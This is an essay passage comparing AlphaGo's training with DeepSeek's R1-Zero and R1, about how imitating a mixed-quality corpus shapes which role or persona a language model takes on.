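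The roles differ in the same way. Silver and colleagues note that Black and White can be swapped in Go without changing the rules, apart from the points that compensate White for moving second. They relied on this by always showing the network the board from the current player's side. Swapping "User" and "Assistant" in R1-Zero's template would change the conversation, because the assistant is there to serve the user. A language model also learns the word "Assistant" only from the text in which it has appeared, so it can inherit traits from earlier assistants, whereas a Go program can play Black without inheriting any from earlier Black players.

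### AlphaGo as a closer match

The original AlphaGo may seem a better comparison, because it imitated people before it began reinforcement learning. The imitation was technically similar in both cases, since AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict a human player's next move and DeepSeek-V3-Base learned to predict the next token in a document. Both then improved by trial and error, with a score for each result.

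This comparison gets the order of events right, explains why reinforcement learning could start, and does not imply that R1-Zero learned without human examples. But it fails because DeepSeek's corpus was not a collection of expert solutions.

Every game in AlphaGo's training data showed people trying to win at Go, so once the network had learned to imitate them, it played a reasonable game without further instructions. DeepSeek's corpus contained many worked solutions, but also wrong answers, fiction, advertising and exam papers with no answers. Predicting this text well sometimes means predicting a mistake, so imitation alone did not settle which task DeepSeek-V3-Base would perform.

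R1 fits the AlphaGo pattern better than R1-Zero does, because its training began with selected solutions, though most of them started out as R1-Zero outputs.

For the persona question, the variety of the corpus matters more than its quality. AlphaGo learned from many players, but they all had the same role and aim. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from people and chatbots in many different roles, so the role in which it answered the first question of R1-Zero's run depended on both the template and the question itself.
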